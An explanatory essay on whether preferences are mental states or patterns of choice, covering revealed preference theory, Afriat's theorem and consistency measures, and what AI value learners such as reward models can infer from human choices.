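# Mentalist and Behaviorist Accounts of Preference, and What a Value Learner Can Learn

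## What is a preference, and why does a value learner need an answer?

A preference is an agent's comparative ranking of options. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, for example, ranks coffee above tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is an evaluation, so it concerns value and not fact. It belongs to an agent, which separates "Franz prefers coffee" from "coffee is better", and it compares two things, which words like "good" and "desired" do not. Economists, psychologists and philosophers all use the term, but they disagree about what the ranking consists in. Their disagreement becomes a practical matter when engineers train AI systems on records of people's preferences to learn what people want.

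*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes an office worker, Franz, who leaves the office and buys a cappuccino at Starbucks. The ordinary explanation is that he had a preference for drinking coffee and believed that there was coffee at Starbucks and none in the office. Few people would object to this explanation, but it is harder to say what the word "preference" refers to in it.

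Behaviorism about preference is the view that the word "preference" refers to a pattern in a person's actual or possible choices. Franz's pattern includes going out for coffee on most mornings when the office has none, and choosing a cappuccino over a tea if offered both. On this view, his preference is nothing beyond that pattern. The view fits most naturally with revealed preference theory in economics, which derives a preference ordering or utility function from observed choices.

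On the mentalist account, Franz's preference is a real state of his mind that helped get him out of his chair. He was in that state before he stood up, and he would have been in it even if his manager had stopped him at the door. Dietrich and List, who are mentalists, compare preferences with electrons, which physicists also never see directly. For them, a mental state counts as a preference mainly because its role is to motivate action. They do not equate mental states with particular brain processes, and they leave aside what it feels like to want coffee.

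Many psychologists would say that Franz may have left his desk with something vaguer than a ranking of coffees, such as thirst, boredom or a pleasant memory of last week's flat white. On this account, he came to rank cappuccino above flat white at the counter, influenced partly by those feelings and partly by the order of the menu and the way the barista put the question. This is a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering or choosing. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic borrows a comparison from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first two assume that each pitch was a ball or a strike before anyone called it, and differ only over how well they report it. A behaviorist might be compared to the scorer,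 who only records the calls. Slovic claims that people often construct their preferences, not that they always do, so Franz could still have had a settled liking for coffee over no coffee all along.

### Orderings, utilities and beliefs

Writers on all sides share one formal vocabulary. Its basic relation is "at least as good as", written $\succcurlyeq$. Franz strictly prefers $A$ to $B$, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succcurlyeq B$ holds and $B \succcurlyeq A$ does not. He is indifferent when both hold. A preference ordering is a relation of this kind with two properties:

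- Completeness: for any two options, $A \succcurlyeq B$ or $B \succcurlyeq A$ (or both).
- Transitivity: if $A \succcurlyeq B$ and $B \succcurlyeq C$, then $A \succcurlyeq C$.

Completeness and transitivity are both more demanding than they seem. Completeness requires a person to have a view on every pair of options. Indifference counts as a view, since it ranks two options equally, but a person may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, without thinking the two equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a well-known example of the difficulty with transitivity. Franz is presented with 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar, the next with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so he is indifferent between each cup and the next. By transitivity he should then be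 indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he isn't, because the last is horribly sweet. Economists generally treat the two properties as part of rationality and leave open how often real people's preferences have them.

A utility function gives preferred options higher numbers: $u(A) > u(B)$ exactly when $A \succ B$. If Franz ranks cappuccino above tea and tea above water, then 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 2 and −5, because only the order matters. A relation that is incomplete or intransitive has no such function. To measure *how much* Franz prefers one drink to another, theorists use lotteries. Suppose he is indifferent between a tea for certain and a ticket that gives him a cappuccino with probability 0.7 and a water otherwise. If water scores 0 and cappuccino scores 1, tea must score 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which this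 procedure gives consistent results. The scores are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and they are not amounts of pleasure. Economists once thought of utility as pleasure and took preference to follow from it, but since the early twentieth century they have started from the preference and used the function to represent it.

Beliefs affect choice because people choose actions but care about outcomes. In Dietrich and List's terms, beliefs represent the world from the agent's perspective, while preferences move the agent to act. Standard decision theory combines them by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a cappuccino after a walk is worth 10 to Franz, staying at his desk without coffee is worth 4, and a wasted walk is worth 0. If he gives probability $p$ to the café being open, going out has an expected utility of $10p$,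 so he goes when $p$ is above 0.4. When a colleague tells him that the café has probably closed, $p$ drops to 0.1 and he stays, though his ranking of the outcomes has not changed. Another man, who values the cappuccino at only 5 and the other outcomes as Franz does, stays at his desk even when he thinks the café is 60 percent likely to be open. An observer would see both men stay at their desks and could not tell from this that Franz doubts the café is open while the other man values the coffee less.

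### Ways of asking

Anyone who wants to know Franz's ranking has to get him to express it somehow, and there are several elicitation methods for doing so.

| Method | A question for Franz | What he gives back |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Which of these three drinks will you have? | One option out of a set |
| Pricing | What is the most you would pay for this cappuccino? Or, once it is yours, the least you would sell it for? | A sum of money |
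| Matching | The small cup costs 3 euros. What price for the large cup would make the two equally good? | The missing value that makes two options equal |
| Rating | How good is this cappuccino, from 1 to 9? | A number for one option at a time |
| Verbal report | Which do you like better, and why? | A description in words |

The methods require different kinds of mental work. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, used ski trips that varied in cost, slope quality, chance of good snow, travel time and night life. In the choice task, people saw fifteen pieces of information and picked one of three trips. In the rating task, they scored a single trip from 1 to 9 and had to make any comparison with other trips in their heads. In the matching task, they saw two trips and filled in the missing price of one so that the two were equally valuable.

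Researchers can also attach financial incentives to people's answers. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) compared liking ratings without incentives, liking ratings with incentives, and incentivized statements of willingness to pay.

Verbal reports of preference are ambiguous. When Franz says he likes cappuccino better, a behaviorist can treat the statement as another piece of his behavior, like his orders at the counter. A mentalist can treat it as Franz's report on his own mind, to which he has privileged access. The two can therefore use the same questionnaire and disagree about what kind of evidence the answers provide.

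### From evidence to a reward function

A latent variable is one that people don't observe directly but infer from, or define by, things they do observe. Physicists, for example, infer an electron from the vapor trail it leaves in a cloud chamber, and statisticians define the cost of living by a formula over the prices of many goods. The electron would be there if nobody had built the chamber, but it is hard to see what the cost of living would be apart from the prices. The observed variables used to measure a latent variable are called its indicators. For preference, the indicators are the data that the elicitation methods above produce. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Dietrich and List quote, named two in 1955, people's actual choices and the satisfaction or dissatisfaction they express.

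A value learner is a machine that infers what people want from evidence about them and acts on the inference. It uses their choices, ratings or comparisons to learn a reward function, which represents numerically how good states, actions or outputs are, and then favors whatever scores high. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known families of such methods. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from observed behavior, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, infers them largely from people's comparisons of a model's answers. Both assume that the human more or less maximizes some reward, and look for the reward function that best explains what the human did.

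"More or less" needs a precise form before a machine can use it. The most common one is called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, E[U(c)])$$

The probability that a person makes choice $c$ grows with the expected utility of $c$, and the number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect. If Franz orders a cappuccino on eight mornings out of ten and tea on the other two, the odds are 4 to 1, so $\exp(\beta(U_{cap} - U_{tea})) = 4$. With $\beta$ set to 1, the gap in utility is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The learner infers that Franz prefers cappuccino to tea by this amount and makes him a cappuccino the next morning.

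### Three things the number could be about

The calculation doesn't determine what the 1.39 measures, and the three accounts differ on this. For a behaviorist, it summarizes Franz's choices on ten mornings and predicts his choice on the eleventh. The learner's target is what Franz would choose from every menu he could face. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists a target like this among those an AI system might align with: "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer." Such a learner is wrong if it mispredicts a choice, including one in a situation nobody has yet observed. But if two reward functions predict the same choices from every menu Franz could face, on this account neither is more correct than the other.

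A mentalist takes the 1.39 as an estimate of something in Franz that produced the orders, and the estimate may be off even when the forecasts are good. Perhaps Franz is trying to cut down on caffeine and orders cappuccino because he wrongly believes that it contains less than the tea. A machine that brings him a cappuccino every morning then predicts his orders well but is wrong about his preference, which is for less caffeine. The behaviorist can reply by looking at more possible choices, including what Franz would order if the menu listed the caffeine in each drink. This brings the two views much closer, but mentalists and behaviorists still disagree about whether a learner that could predict all of those choices could be wrong about what Franz prefers.

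If Franz constructs his preference at the counter, the 1.39 describes Franz and the counter together. A learner then needs to know how a question and a setting turn his thirst, habits and reasons into an order. Its typical mistake is to treat a ranking produced by one way of asking as a standing fact about him. For some pairs of drinks, he might have no preference unless the setting is specified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people construct preferences through interaction, an AI system that interacts with them helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimize. An app that shows Franz a picture of a cappuccino each morning would partly shape the choices it uses as evidence of his preferences.

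A behaviorist counts the two teas as part of the pattern, just as much as the eight cappuccinos. A mentalist asks whether the teas were mistakes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) treats behavior as the product of both preferences and irrationalities, meaning ineffective attempts to achieve those preferences. On that view, Franz may have wanted a cappuccino on all ten mornings and misread the menu on two. Someone who thinks Franz forms the preference on the spot would ask what was different about the counter on those two days.

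Much work on AI alignment does not say what it means by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values and that 82 percent used preferences to stand in for them. They collected papers that cite four influential ones, among them *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), so the sample was likely to lean toward preferences. The 79 percent is also a rough figure, because the readers agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined value. That is not much better than chance when most papers get the same verdict (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, the designers of many systems seem never to have said what their reward function was supposed to represent.

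To say what a value learner should learn, we have to know whether choices are enough to define a preference, whether preferences explain choices or only describe them, and whether different ways of asking reveal the same ranking. If they don't, it matters whether people form preferences as they answer, whether a preference causes the choices and answers used to measure it or only summarizes them, and whether anything inside a person or a language model corresponds to it. We also need to know whether preference is a natural latent, a hidden variable that differently built minds are bound to share, and whether it can be one only if mentalism is true. The remaining questions are how much a machine can recover from behavior alone, what current reward models learn from human ratings, and which kind of preference a value learner should aim to learn.

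## Can preference be defined by what people choose?

A behaviorist who defines preference as a pattern in choices has to say which patterns count without referring to a ranking in anyone's head. The American economist Paul Samuelson took up this problem in 1938. The theory of demand already started from preference rather than pleasure, but nobody could observe a preference ordering either. Samuelson hoped to free the theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). He proposed starting from purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when he could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one he bought. The theory then needs only conditions for such purchases to be consistent with one another.

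### Two trips to the market

Suppose Franz buys loose rice and beans by the kilo. On Monday, rice costs 1 euro a kilo and beans cost 2. He buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans for 5 euros, when 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans would have cost 4. On Friday the prices are swapped. He buys 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, again for 5 euros, when Monday's basket would have cost 4.

These purchases conflict. On Monday Franz could have bought (2, 1) and had a euro left to add more rice and beans, but he chose (1, 2). If he prefers more food to less, he must rank (1, 2) strictly above (2, 1). By the same reasoning, his Friday purchase implies that he ranks (2, 1) strictly above (1, 2), and no ordering can do both.

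If he instead buys (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Friday, he spends 4 euros each time, and the other basket would have cost 5. The conflict disappears, but only because neither purchase reveals how he ranks the two baskets.

To state the general rules, let $x^t$ be the basket a shopper buys on trip $t$ and $p^t$ the prices on that trip, so that $p^t \cdot x$ is what basket $x$ would have cost. Write $x^t\,R\,x^s$ when $x^s$ cost no more than $x^t$ on trip $t$, and $x^t\,P\,x^s$ when it cost strictly less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define three axioms:

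- Weak axiom: there are no two trips with $x^t\,R\,x^s$ and $x^s\,P\,x^t$.
- Strong axiom: there is no chain of purchases, each standing in relation $R$ to a different next one, that returns to its starting point.
- Generalized axiom: there is no chain $x^1\,R\,x^2\,R \dots R\,x^K$ with $x^K\,P\,x^1$.

With two goods, checking pairs of trips is enough, so the weak and generalized axioms coincide. With three goods, purchases can satisfy the weak axiom and still violate the generalized one. Suppose Franz buys a kilo of rice for 2 euros when beans cost 1 and lentils 3, a kilo of beans for 2 when lentils cost 1 and rice 3, and a kilo of lentils for 2 when rice costs 1 and beans 3. No two of these trips conflict, but together they rank rice above beans, beans above lentils, and lentils above rice.

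In 1950 the Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the strong axiom. According to Beck (2024) in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the conditions on choice and the older theory of preference orderings turned out to have the same implications for demand. Any shopper who meets the conditions buys as if he were maximizing a utility function. The generalized axiom is slightly weaker because it allows ties. If rice and beans both cost 1 euro and Franz buys (1, 3) one day and (3, 1) the next, he violates the strong axiom but not the generalized one, since he may be indifferent between the two bundles.

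Samuelson's program was meant to remove utility, but it had led to a theorem that brought utility back. According to Isaac, Samuelson accepted by 1947 that the two approaches could complement each other. In *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, Wong disputes that Samuelson completed his program or that his various contributions are consistent with one another.

### Afriat's construction

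A real shopper leaves behind only a finite list of purchases. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that he published in 1967, took up the problem of turning such a list into a utility function. The theorem that now carries his name states that a list of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom exactly when there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of trips,

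$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of $x^t$, the basket bought on trip $t$, and $\lambda^t$ converts a euro of spending on that trip into utility. A basket that would have cost a euro more than $x^t$ on trip $t$ can have at most $\lambda^t$ more utility. One that would have cost a euro less must have at least $\lambda^t$ less utility.

In Franz's conflicting purchases, the basket he didn't buy was a euro cheaper each time. The inequalities become $u^F \le u^M - \lambda^M$ and $u^M \le u^F - \lambda^F$ (M for Monday, F for Friday), so each utility would have to be lower than the other. After the swap, the other basket was a euro more expensive each time, so the minus signs become plus signs. Both inequalities then hold if both utilities are 0 and both $\lambda$s are 1.

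With these numbers in hand, anyone can write down a utility for every possible basket, including ones Franz never bought:

$$U(x) = \min_t \{\, u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\}$$

For the swapped purchases, $U$ is the smaller of (rice + 2 × beans) and (2 × rice + beans), minus 4. Both of his baskets score 0, and no other basket he could have bought for the same money scores higher.

The theorem does assume that some small change to Franz's basket would always make him better off. Without this assumption, any purchases would fit the theory, because a man who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. With it, $U$ is automatically concave, meaning roughly that extra food never becomes more valuable to him as he gets more of it. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, call this one of the result's "more curious features". So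 no finite list of purchases at fixed prices per kilo could show that a shopper's preferences are not concave, and two people with different rankings can make identical purchases.

### When choices fix exactly one ordering

Choices from small menus are more informative than choices in markets. Suppose Franz chooses from every possible menu of drinks and takes exactly one drink each time. His choices are contraction consistent if, whenever he takes a drink from a menu, he also takes it from any smaller menu that still contains it. If his choices meet this condition, exactly one preference ordering of the drinks fits them.

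To see why, we can rank one drink above another when Franz takes it from the menu containing just those two. Say he takes cappuccino over tea and tea over water. Offered all three, he can't take tea, because contraction consistency would then make him take tea over cappuccino. He can't take water either, because he would then have to take water over tea. So he takes cappuccino, and by the same condition he takes cappuccino over water. The ranking is therefore transitive, and it is complete because he takes something from every pair. Any other ordering would rank some pair differently and so contradict his choice from that pair.

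If Franz may find several drinks on a menu equally acceptable, contraction consistency is no longer enough. Dziewulski and colleagues instead give the congruence axiom, which Marcel Richter found in 1966. It has the same form as the generalized axiom, with "acceptable when the other was available" in place of $R$ and "acceptable when the other was available but not acceptable" in place of $P$. It guarantees an ordering, and if the menus include every pair, the ordering is again unique.

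Uniqueness depends on those pairs. If Franz only ever sees the menu of three and takes cappuccino, we don't know whether he ranks tea above water. A hundred drinks make 4,950 pairs, and baskets of food make infinitely many. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if a shopper's purchases do not rank basket A at least as high as basket B, directly or through a chain of comparisons, then some ordering fits all the purchases and ranks B strictly above A. Franz's swapped purchases meet this condition. With both $\lambda$s at 1, his utilities for the Monday and Friday baskets could be 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1.

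A finite list of purchases is usually consistent with more than one preference ordering. Each ordering can be represented by many utility functions, all of which imply the same choices between sure things. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whose defense of behaviorism Dietrich and List criticize, would treat these functions as the same theory. Differences between orderings matter more, because any two orderings imply different choices from at least one menu.

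This is a problem for the behaviorist definition. If only actual choices count, Franz has no preference between most pairs of baskets. If possible choices count too, he may have a complete ordering, but it consists mostly of facts about what he would do in situations he never faces. His purchases are then evidence for the ordering rather than the ordering itself. The behaviorist still has an advantage over the mentalist, since an experimenter could in principle offer Franz any one of the missing pairs. But she can't offer him all of them, especially before his tastes change.

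### What counts as the same menu

An observer must know what the options were to infer a ranking from choices. Suppose the market sells rice and beans only in one-kilo bags, and Franz has 3 euros each time. He buys a bag of rice when rice costs 3 and beans 2, and a bag of beans when the prices are reversed. His choices violate the generalized axiom, but a man who cares only about the number of bags could make them, because he couldn't buy anything with the euro he would save. Dziewulski and colleagues use a similar example and add that the axiom holds again if the shopper can spend leftover money on something divisible, even something the observer never sees.

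The observer must also assume that the ranking does not change. If Franz had guests on Monday who love beans, his two trips to the market were not inconsistent. Beck discusses a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day but switches to tea the next because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. Amartya Sen's dinner guest, who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two, violates contraction consistency in a similar way.

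An economist can repair each case by describing the options more finely, as "tea before a meeting" or "the last apple". But if every option includes the date, no two choices come from the same menu, so no choice can violate an axiom or help predict the next one. Someone has to decide which differences between situations matter to the chooser before the choices define a preference. A mentalist will say that this decision relies on knowing what Franz has in mind. A behaviorist could answer that the right description is the least detailed one that still predicts well. That makes the decision an empirical matter, though it requires observing many more choices than a single ordering does.

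People's choices vary even when the menu and the situation stay the same. Franz ordered eight cappuccinos and two teas from the same menu on ten similar mornings. The theory with ties would have to call him indifferent, even though he chose cappuccino four times as often as tea. Economists can instead use a random utility model, in which each choice comes from an ordering drawn from a probability distribution. Franz's choices are then evidence about that distribution rather than about a single ordering.

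### How well real purchases pass

Most people break the axioms at some point, so researchers measure by how much. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference over another basket only if that basket cost at most $e$ times what the shopper spent. Lowering $e$ leaves fewer comparisons and so fewer conflicts. The index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which no conflict remains. Franz spent 5 euros on each conflicting trip when the other basket cost 4, so his index is 4/5, or 0.8.

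A score of 0.8 is often read as waste, meaning that Franz may have been able to get the same satisfaction for up to a fifth less money. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) supports this reading by showing that, under mild conditions, getting the most utility for one's money is equivalent to reaching a given utility at the least cost. The same score could also mean that Franz can't tell similar baskets apart.

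Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, applied the index to 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 consecutive months. In a 22-round experiment, the same people also divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that one account, picked at random, would pay out.

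| | Dividing tokens | Buying meat and vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| People with no violation | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Simulated random scores above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People classed as approximate utility maximizers | 77.1% | 22.7% |

The averages are high, and earlier studies found similar ones, from 0.881 to 0.979 in experiments on risky choices and 0.976 and 0.99 in supermarket data. But a high score is impressive only if a careless shopper would have scored lower, that is, if the test has power. If Franz spends 4 euros one week and 8 the next at unchanged prices, he can't break the axiom whatever he buys, because he couldn't have afforded the second basket in the first week. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated people who chose at random from the same budgets. Very few scored above 0.9, so the tests had power.

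The last row of the table uses a tougher test. The researchers kept each person's budgets, shuffled that person's spending shares among them 10,000 times, and called the person an approximate maximizer if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real one. Most people passed in the experiment but fewer than a quarter did in the supermarket, although the average index was almost the same. So for most shoppers, a score around 0.95 is weak evidence that an ordering lies behind their purchases.

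Consistency in one setting also did not carry over to the other. The rank correlation between people's scores with tokens and their scores with groceries was close to zero. In a separate experiment with 302 people, the correlations between scores on risky, social and food decisions ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

Some of the inconsistency in the supermarket may come from changing tastes. When the researchers pooled a shopper's spring and autumn purchases, the index fell by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when they split the same purchases at random. The difference is real but tiny. The researchers found similar differences between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases. Some of the inconsistency may also come from how they reconstructed the menus. They treated all meat as one good, averaged its shelf price over each month, and assumed that people's ranking of meat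 and vegetables doesn't depend on what else they buy.

The index also misses some violations. Suppose that at prices (1, 1) Franz buys (1, 3) when (2, 2) costs the same 4 euros, and that at prices (2, 1) he buys (2, 2) for 6 euros when (1, 3) costs 5. His choices violate the generalized axiom, but the slightest reduction in $e$ removes the conflict, so his index is 1. Murphy and Banerjee found that most violations in three of the four studies they reviewed were of this kind.

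A shopper can satisfy the generalized axiom without maximizing anything. If Franz always spends half his money on rice and half on beans, he never has to compare two baskets, but he buys what he would buy if he were maximizing the quantity of rice times the quantity of beans. A shopper can also satisfy the axiom while choosing badly. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a person who buys a claim to 1 euro if one of two equally likely events happens, when the same money would have bought a claim to 2 euros if the other happens. This satisfies the axiom because a single purchase can't conflict with itself.

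### Predicting choices nobody has seen

Economists mostly want the fitted function for forecasting. In a passage that Beck quotes, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe the usual procedure. To predict what people would choose from new menus, an economist picks a family of utility functions with a few adjustable parameters, estimates the parameters from observed choices from other menus, and works out which option in each new menu has the highest utility.

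This procedure doesn't require the function to exist in anyone's head. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson drew a comparison with Galileo's ball, which rolls down a slope "as if" to minimize a certain quantity. Physicists can use the formula to predict the ball's motion without assuming that the ball has a goal.

However, the inferred preferences depend heavily on which family of functions the economist considers. Franz's swapped purchases fit rice × beans as well as they fit the function that Afriat's method produced. If both foods cost 1 euro and he has 4 euros, both functions predict that he will buy (2, 2). But if rice costs 1 and beans 4, rice × beans predicts two kilos of rice and half a kilo of beans, while the other function predicts four kilos of rice and no beans. If she considers only functions of the form rice$^a$ × beans$^{1-a}$, a single trip determines the ordering, since Franz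 spent half his money on rice and $a$ must therefore be one half, but she assumed most of that ordering when she chose the form.

Forecasts also depend on the ranking staying the same after the data end. Chen and colleagues fitted functions with one parameter for the weight on meat relative to vegetables and another for how readily people replace one with the other. The estimated weight on meat was lower in spring than in any other season, so a function fitted only to winter purchases would tend to predict too much meat in April.

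## Do preferences explain choices, or only describe them?

An economist can fit a utility function to Franz's winter purchases and use it to predict what he will buy in April without deciding what the function represents. That decision matters when someone asks why Franz bought beans. A mentalist can explain the purchase by saying that he prefers beans to rice, but a behaviorist takes those words to mean only that he tends to buy beans when he could buy rice.

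### Mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argued that economists should do without the mental state. Dietrich and List, who reject this conclusion, divide the position into three claims:

- Evidence: only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory.
- Content: an economic theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
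- Method: an economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function.

Gul and Pesendorfer don't mind economists getting ideas for models from psychology, but they object to using psychology to test the models. In a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, they argue that no physical examination could show how risk-averse Franz, the person in their example, is, and that only his choices can reveal it.

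Dietrich and List reply that no science fixes its evidence in advance. Physicists had only theoretical grounds for believing in the Higgs boson until they built a machine that could detect it. They also point out that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. A person might take the first drink on the menu that is good enough instead of maximizing, and only research can settle whether people choose this way. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because the theory has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

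### The argument for mentalism

Dietrich and List distinguish two views called revealed preference theory. The epistemological thesis is that choices are the only evidence economists may use. The ontological thesis is that choices and patterns in choices are the only things an economic theory gives us reason to believe in, so mental states have no place in the theory.

An economist can accept the epistemological thesis and still be a mentalist. She might look only at Franz's receipts and treat them as evidence of his state of mind. Only the ontological thesis is behaviorist, and even that thesis can be limited to how economists use the word "preference" in their work. Beck notes that an economist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine, meaning something in her mind, and use the same word at work for a pattern in choices.

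Dietrich and List argue against the ontological thesis from three premises:

1. Our best economic theories of decision-making commit us to relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever our best theories commit us to as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

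They conclude that we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. In the technical sense used here, a theory commits us to whatever appears in every acceptable interpretation of it. The standard theory of particle physics committed physicists to the Higgs boson before anyone had detected one, because the theory could not be true without it. Similarly, every interpretation of utility theory contains an ordering or a utility function.

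An economist could resist the second premise by accepting utility theory only as "empirically adequate", a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. She would then believe what the theory implies about observable things and take no position on the rest. Dietrich and List answer that working scientists don't treat electrons this way.

She could also say that we have independent reasons to doubt the theory. In Chen and colleagues' study of Chinese supermarket customers, fewer than a quarter passed the tougher test for maximizing utility. But Dietrich and List suspect that few economists would want to defend behaviorism by attacking their own theories. They add that an idealized model can still describe something real, as a simplified model of a volcano does.

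The premises show only that something real corresponds to the ordering in the economist's model. To conclude that it is a state of Franz's mind, Dietrich and List add that playing the role of a preference is a sign of being a mental state. This is the weakest step, because "playing the role" can mean two things. A relation in a model plays the role of a preference if Franz always takes the option it ranks highest, whereas a mental state plays that role if it moves him to act.

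If Franz's choices are contraction consistent, the drinks he takes from each pair give an ordering, and he always takes the highest-ranked drink available. This ordering records real facts about his choices, but it didn't cause them. A wedding ring's center of mass is similar. Its position is a fact about the world, and physicists use it to predict how the ring will fall, but it lies in the hole, where there is no object.

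Dietrich and List partly concede this, writing that when choices fix exactly one ordering, whether the preference is anything beyond the choices might be a "primarily metaphysical" question. To show that the ordering stands for something in Franz, they need cases where the choices alone are not enough. Philosophers have proposed two main cases, one about belief and one about causes.

### Sam and the wasabi

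In an example Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. An economist who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoon will probably mispredict what she does next time. We can't learn what she prefers from her choice alone, as we could if a preference were just a choice.

If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, her choice alone does not show that she likes it, because she might have mistaken it for avocado. Similarly, a man might stay at his desk because he doubts that the café is open or because he cares little for coffee. We can infer Sam's values from her choice only if we know what she believed, and we can infer what she believed only if we know her values. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes this as a circle from which the behaviorist has no satisfactory way out.

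Models of shopping usually avoid the problem by assuming that buyers know what they are buying. Elsewhere, a behaviorist can answer that "preference" is a technical term in economics, a point Beck takes from the philosopher Christopher Clarke. In this technical sense, a preference is what a person would choose in given circumstances, which include her beliefs. So Sam has a preference for eating this paste when she believes it is avocado.

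Guala objects that this brings back the kind of psychological concept that the behaviorist wanted to remove. Whether that matters depends on the behaviorist's reason for removing it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, wants a theory that applies whatever the mental causes of choice are, because people choose from habit, impulse, obligation and long deliberation, and because economists' models also fit the choices of rats and pigeons. She doesn't deny that people have minds. A behaviorist with this aim can include beliefs in the theory as long as she leaves out motives.

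Thoma developed this reply in a separate defense of revealed preference theory, which Beck summarizes. She sets two conditions on how an economist describes the options:

- The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about her options, provided her beliefs are consistent with one another.
- It must include any feature the agent perceives if its presence or absence would change her choice.

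For Sam, the description must therefore mention avocado, but it can leave out the spoon's color if she would eat the paste from any spoon.

Beck asks why some perceived features change a choice and others don't. He answers that the agent's motives are sensitive to some features and not to others. If so, an economist who looks for the features that affect choice is looking for what a mentalist would call the objects of Sam's preferences. Thoma's proposal would then be mentalist, even though it avoids the word "preference".

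This rejoinder seems hasty. An economist can find out that the color of the spoon makes no difference to Sam's choice by changing the spoon, just as a doctor can find out which foods give a patient a rash without knowing how they do it. The two accounts may pick out the same features, but the economist need not have known Sam's motives to find them. She did have to know what Sam believed, so the argument from belief defeats a behaviorist who wants to explain choices without any mental states. One can still be a behaviorist about preference, but only by being a mentalist about belief.

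### Can a choice explain itself?

The argument from causality relies on the fact that nothing causes itself. Economists often say that people choose things because of their preferences. But if Franz's preference for cappuccino is his choosing cappuccino, then "he chose it because he preferred it" means that he chose it because he chose it.

A behaviorist can point out that the pattern includes much more than this morning's order. Fitting one choice into a pattern might explain it in a modest way. Kate Vredenburgh has defended this idea, and Thoma also finds it plausible. Thoma quotes an older version from the economist Little, who compared the pattern to a map of England. People make the map only by looking at the terrain, but someone lost in the terrain can still learn from the map. So "because he prefers it" has some content, since it implies that this morning's cappuccino was no accident,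 but it doesn't give a cause.

Vredenburgh and others have also tried to show that patterns in choice can be causes. They use an account on which $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. The intervention has to be surgical, so it changes $X$ directly and cuts it off from its usual causes. Beck tests this idea on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which links preferences between simple options to preferences between lotteries:

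$$L \succcurlyeq L' \iff pL + (1-p)L'' \succcurlyeq pL' + (1-p)L''$$

Let $L$ be a coffee, $L'$ a tea, $L''$ no drink, and $p$ one half. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss for a coffee or nothing to a coin toss for a tea or nothing. The chance of getting nothing is the same in both tosses, so only the difference between coffee and tea should matter.

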